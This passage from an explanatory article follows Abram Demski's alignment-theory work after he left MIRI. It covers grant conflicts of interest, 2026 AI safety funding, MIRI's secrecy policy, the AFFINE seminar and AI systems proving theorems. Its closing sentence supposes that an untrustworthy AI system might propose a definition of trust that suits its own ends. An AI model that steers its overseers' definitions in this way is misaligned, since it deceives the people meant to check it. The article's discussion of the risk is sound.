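Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares both served as recommenders in the 2025 round. This looks awkward because MIRI received $1.6 million. In SFF's 2021 round, recommenders had to declare conflicts of interest, and the group voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could not fund the organisation or join the discussion of it, except to answer questions. The 2025 announcement does not mention a conflict rule.

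Self-dealing probably doesn't explain MIRI's grant. Bourgon and Soares sat on the Main Track, which supplied $46,000, less than 3% of the total. If the 2021 rule still applied, even that came from their four colleagues on that track. The rest came from the Freedom Track, whose members were Nell Watson, Mowshowitz and an anonymous third person. Bourgon and Soares could in principle have influenced those three in conversation, since SFF lets recommenders talk outside the formal process.

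The Eisenstat grant is a less obvious case. The Main Track was its largest source, and SFF split the money equally between MIRI and another receiving charity, so about $296,500 would pass through an organisation that two of the track's six members helped to lead. The money was for Eisenstat's research, not MIRI's own budget, and SFF did not publish how much each recommender gave. The grant does show that MIRI was willing to act as a receiving charity for an individual theorist in 2025, though it had decided in 2024 not to sponsor the team as a group.

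### The scale of funding in 2026

All these sums are small beside the largest grants now going to AI safety. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, by the alignment organisation Resolution, reports a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy. The full grant is more than four times the total SFF recommended in 2025, and the base alone is 750 times Demski's 2025 budget.

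Resolution received the money for work that is partly theoretical. It argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and plans to combine researchers with large amounts of computing to produce "semiautomated alignment theory". Demski had mentioned the same possibility to his donors with much less confidence. The comparison with Demski's budget is crude because part of Resolution's money will pay for staff and computing that a lone theorist does not need. The base also includes a small budget for grants to alignment researchers elsewhere, so some of the money could eventually reach independent theorists.

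In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave small grants totalling $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Regrantors are trusted individuals to whom Manifund gives budgets to award as they see fit. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training data and a model's design determine its behaviour in new situations. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records another grant of $1,557,000 in January 2025, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. SFF recommended $276,000 later that year, before the merger.

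Manifund treats its regrants as if they were shares in a start-up and calculates that the $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting altogether. This makes the programme look more successful than it is, because a large later grant shows that another funder was convinced, which is some evidence of good work but does not measure progress on alignment. Manifund also picked the example while raising money for its next round. Still, Timaeus would have been a reasonable bet for a funder wanting results in a few years, because people can test its theory on existing neural networks, which nobody can yet do with a tiling theorem.

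Other funders have grown too. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project and put total support at £27 million. The research nonprofit FAR.AI obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds, some of it for climate change and animal welfare.

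How quickly funding arrives depends on who receives it as well as how much money is available. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from a first conversation to a confirmed $160 million in six weeks, while Demski and his donor needed about six months to arrange a $100,000 transfer. An organisation usually has a legal structure for receiving grants before it asks for one, but Demski had to find his after the donor had agreed to pay. Regrantors can help people in his position because they make small grants quickly, typically between $5,000 and $50,000 according to Manifund (2025). A researcher with Demski's budget would need about three $50,000 grants every year.

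## How did the research fare without an institution?

Demski left MIRI wanting to work in the open. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* he wrote that he felt somewhat burned out on "highly secretive work" after his time there, because he found it hard to see how such work could do any good. People at MIRI had the idea that if they came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he never learned what. He also believed that secret research is significantly slower because it misses the feedback public research gets.

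He made an exception for work roughly about dangerous AI capabilities, though he considered the line between capabilities and safety shaky. He admitted that the story of how public work helps is also "fraught".

### MIRI's case for secrecy

Some people at MIRI thought secrecy made research faster. MIRI's *2018 Update*, which Nate Soares signed, announced that most results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Some work in Demski's field was still public, and the update referred readers to his recent write-up with Garrabrant.

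MIRI worried that a good theory of how to aim a powerful AI system might also help people build one. Soares gave interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, as an example of mathematics whose publication could never have made computers faster. His contrasting example was probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its own results would resemble, so it preferred to wait before publishing them, possibly for a very long time.

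Soares reported that the worry also made researchers avoid ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they knew their ideas would stay private. Under the new policy they could develop an idea first and decide about publication later, and they would spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. Michael Faraday filled notebooks with observations about electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could safely ignore the notebooks and wait for the equations.

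This partly answers Demski's question about impact. MIRI would spread its ideas once they were clear enough, or share them earlier if a trustworthy project with a strong interest in deconfusion "comes knocking". The update named no such project and did not say how anyone would know that the ideas were ready, so a researcher at MIRI understandably found the plan unclear.

MIRI also acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, reduce useful criticism from outside and give donors less to judge it by. It called these drawbacks "substantial" but still expected to make faster progress overall. Demski and MIRI agreed that secrecy reduces feedback but disagreed about how much that matters. Both relied on impressions. Researchers may well have more ideas when they work in secret but also take longer to find out which are wrong.

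In an example from Demski's own subject, Soares wrote in the update that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", since he was not putting much time into writing papers. Outsiders could not check the solution or build on it in the meantime. When Demski and colleagues summarised the history of tiling in their 2025 abstract, they mentioned serious obstacles to the logical approach but no solution by Soares.

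### What he did in the open

Demski's first public project after MIRI ran from January to April 2025 at AI Safety Camp, where he mentored Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport. According to AI Safety Camp (2025), he gave a talk on his research agenda most weeks and met each mentee individually. All four helped revise *Understanding Trust* (dated 11 March), which he had drafted in 2024, and Hsia and Rapoport contributed enough to become co-authors.

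In January 2026, Demski reported that the weekly meetings were still going after the camp and that anyone interested could ask to join. By then he had published his second conference paper, *Communication & Trust*, and spent November 2025 at Inkhaven, a writing residency where he published a post every day. Inkhaven exhausted him, but he called it a big success because it got him to write about many things he had been putting off, though perhaps more roughly than he otherwise would have.

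In one of the November posts, Demski reviewed in detail "condensation", a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, whose tiling result for logical inductors he had built on. Demski wrote that most of his hope for the coming year came from this theory, because it might help define ideas such as agency and corrigibility for minds that change the concepts they think with. He could still draw on Eisenstat's ideas even though the two now raised money separately. Demski had also hoped that working publicly would bring quick responses, and within about a week of writing up some ideas for machine-learning research in January, he found someone who wanted to try experiments based on them.

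Publishing the recorded talks went less well. They were meant to become a public video course, but Demski dislikes listening to himself and found it hard even to review other people's edits. About nine months after the camp ended, he had posted two videos, lightly edited by AI, and said more would follow very soon. When MIRI decided to publish less, it said that publishing takes work, and someone working alone has no communications staff to do it.

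At least one reader also built on the published theorems, which nobody outside MIRI could have done if the results had appeared only in an internal memo. The follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption that Demski and his co-authors had found hardest to defend. It also suggests that *Communication & Trust* could help answer the open question of what happens when an agent's successor forms its beliefs separately instead of sharing the agent's.

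None of this shows that Demski works faster now than he did at MIRI. Part of his work there was private, so outsiders cannot count it. More than secrecy also changed. He lost months in 2024 to MIRI's decision process and to looking for money, and by 2026 he had funding and much better AI tools.

In autumn 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who was still working on tiling. Less than a year later, he had two co-authors and a regular group. Much of that growth came from his openness, since he found his mentees by publicly asking for collaborators.

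Demski also became a mentor for the summer 2026 round of MATS, a research mentoring programme. According to *Abram Demski*, MATS's page for applicants, they should be able to read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility. Knowledge of updateless decision theory is preferred, as is knowledge of logical induction, though it matters less. Mentoring may produce more colleagues, but it also takes time from the person with the most experience of the problem.

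### Did the team need a home?

The reader who had drafted and then dropped an open letter against the closure was already trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship for the researchers when MIRI announced that the team would leave. This person was also advising them on how to form an independent organisation, but the team had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. The reader expected to start with an umbrella organisation for individual researchers and hoped it would become a more organised team.

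Another commenter wanted an umbrella organisation to coordinate only administration, without a shared research agenda. They thought it would probably be a good sign if researchers drifted towards the same questions, but that this should not be a goal. The first organiser mostly agreed, and said that people should not have to give up what seemed most promising to them to work more closely together.

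Theorists have good reason to want this freedom. Nobody knows which approach to agent foundations is right, and a shared agenda could put everyone on the wrong one. But a loosely organized group has trouble raising money, because a funder has to judge each researcher separately and no leader can promise what the group will do. A third commenter complained mainly that the team still had no new institution.

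AFFINE, the network set up after the closure, was the attempt to create an institution, but its grant applications for the former MIRI researchers had brought in little, and in practice it was an umbrella organisation that offered them little support. The person who reported the grant results hoped that somebody would found a more structured organisation or join AFFINE and make it a better home.

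### AFFINE becomes a school

AFFINE next planned to train new people. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for at least $179,520 to bring about 35 people to Hostačov, a chateau in the Czech countryside, for a month of study. With more money, AFFINE would keep about ten of them on for another eleven months. Mateusz Bagiński, a theorist who had studied under the former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, would design the programme and choose the participants. The other organisers included a long-time builder of AI safety projects who goes by the name plex. AFFINE later called Bagiński its creator. He did create the seminar, but the AFFINE network is older, and plex lists the network's website among the results of his own work.

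Demski commented that he was enthusiastic, wanted to be involved and had some trust in the taste of plex and Bagiński. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought a lot of progress could be made in agent foundations. He advised the organisers to show participants why the problem is interesting instead of persuading them that it is hard, because people who expect an extremely difficult problem tend not to come up with promising ideas.

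Johannes C. Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research himself, made the sharpest criticism. He thought the proposal did not explain how people become good at such research. His own students would escape into linear algebra, which may be hard but has a clear path, when they should have stayed with a question that had no obvious next step. Bagiński replied that participants first needed to know which lines of thought had already failed and why. He promised to put a lot of effort into the skills Mayer described, but did not expect most people to acquire them. Mayer still thought the project worth doing and became one of its mentors.

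A private funder had covered the seminar's costs by 16 February 2026. AFFINE moved it from March to 28 April–28 May, and thirty people took part. According to the organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, Demski was one of nineteen mentors, some of whom stayed for only part of the month. The retrospective's description of a typical day, a composite of several days, includes a remote talk by Demski on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people make it a target.

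The organisers had trouble with that law too. They told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants did not believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through, according to one participant, the organisers told everyone to stop because they were putting far too much effort into producing something to show. The organisers concluded that they should have stated the goal outright, which was ambitious theory that nobody could finish in a month.

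A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. The setting may have raised these scores, since people tend to give high marks just after spending a month in a chateau with new friends. The organisers themselves say the numbers don't matter, and they could not measure whether anyone had learned to think more freely. It will take years to find out whether the seminar produced any theorists.

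Benson-Tilsen had warned that the month might partly go to waste without the year to follow. The organisers' own estimates supported him. They valued the seminar alone at 44% of the full programme, and the seminar plus a minimal fellowship, for about $60,000 more, at 70%. After the seminar, AFFINE said it would still like to start a longer fellowship. Its core team, now Bagiński, Julia Persson and Noa "Ouro" Hölzer, planned to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared the next event. Bagiński has since opened applications for a second seminar, which will run through January 2027 in southern Portugal.

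AFFINE hopes eventually to build a hub and support several research organisations. MATS already lists Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE, so he has an institutional title again. But he reported that grants and donations for his own research had paid for 2025 and 2026, and AFFINE has spent the money it raised publicly on seminars, doing more to find new theorists than to give established ones an institutional home.

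### Theory for AI systems to work on

Long before the seminar, people in this field had answered the complaint that their work was too slow. They argued that AI systems might soon do much of the research, and that somebody would then need to have good questions ready for them. Tamsin Leake made this case in *Orthogonal* when founding the alignment organisation of that name. Leake wanted Orthogonal to do research that people working closely with AI would want to speed up, and that there would be more time for if others held back their AI systems. Hölzer, who now helps to run AFFINE, came from Orthogonal.

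By 2026 this was no longer a distant prospect. Willison (2026) reported in *1st August 2026* that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. At the prices of an existing OpenAI model, each solution cost less than $2,000, which is about what Demski's Patreon page brought in each month in late 2024. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who writes on AI safety, argued the same year that there may be a brief window before superintelligence in which AI could do orders of magnitude more safety work than people can, and that the field is already behind in preparing for it.

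Fast automated proofs help Demski's programme less than they help most mathematics, because he is still looking for the right theorem to prove. For example, an AI system could have quickly proved his second theorem in *Understanding Trust*, and a proof checker could have confirmed it. But Demski and his co-authors were unhappy with the theorem because it assumed away the difficulty, a flaw that a proof checker can't detect.

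Demski tells MATS applicants much the same thing, writing that a person's fit for the project is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". A strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are worth having, and a strong philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. Taken literally, the formula implies that if AI made everyone ten times better at mathematics, each bit of philosophical skill would add ten times as much to a person's fit, but someone with no philosophical skill would still score zero.

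The *AFFINE* retrospective reaches a similar conclusion. Its organisers expect AI to keep improving fastest at well-specified problems, where training can easily reward a right answer. They expect a shortage of people who understand what the problem is to hold up alignment research, and add that it is very hard to judge intellectual work you could not do yourself. But they run a seminar that teaches people to find the right questions, so they have an interest in that skill staying scarce. AI may also get better at open-ended work sooner than they expect.

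The retrospective also quotes Demski, who called Claude 4.8 "over some sort of tipping point for me" and felt he could now keep going and making progress. He had been considerably less hopeful when he told donors that AI might speed up the research, but perhaps too late. The argument depends on whether the model was helping him with proofs or with choosing what to prove, which he does not specify in that remark.

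Some parts of Demski's programme are precise enough to give to an AI system that proves theorems, such as the open questions at the end of *Tiling Without Omniscience*. The problem of trust between a person and a machine with different concepts is still far too vague for that, and Demski has called his own ideas about it murky. If proofs keep getting easier to produce, he should leave more of the self-trust mathematics to AI and spend his own time on trust between people and machines, a subject he has recently moved towards.

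Proofs that take little human effort also weaken the argument that agent foundations research cannot produce results in time, since MIRI's leaders formed that view when people had to do nearly all of the work. But this applies only to work that a machine can check. When an AI system proposes a definition of trust, someone still has to decide whether to accept it, and an untrustworthy system might propose a definition that suits its own ends.
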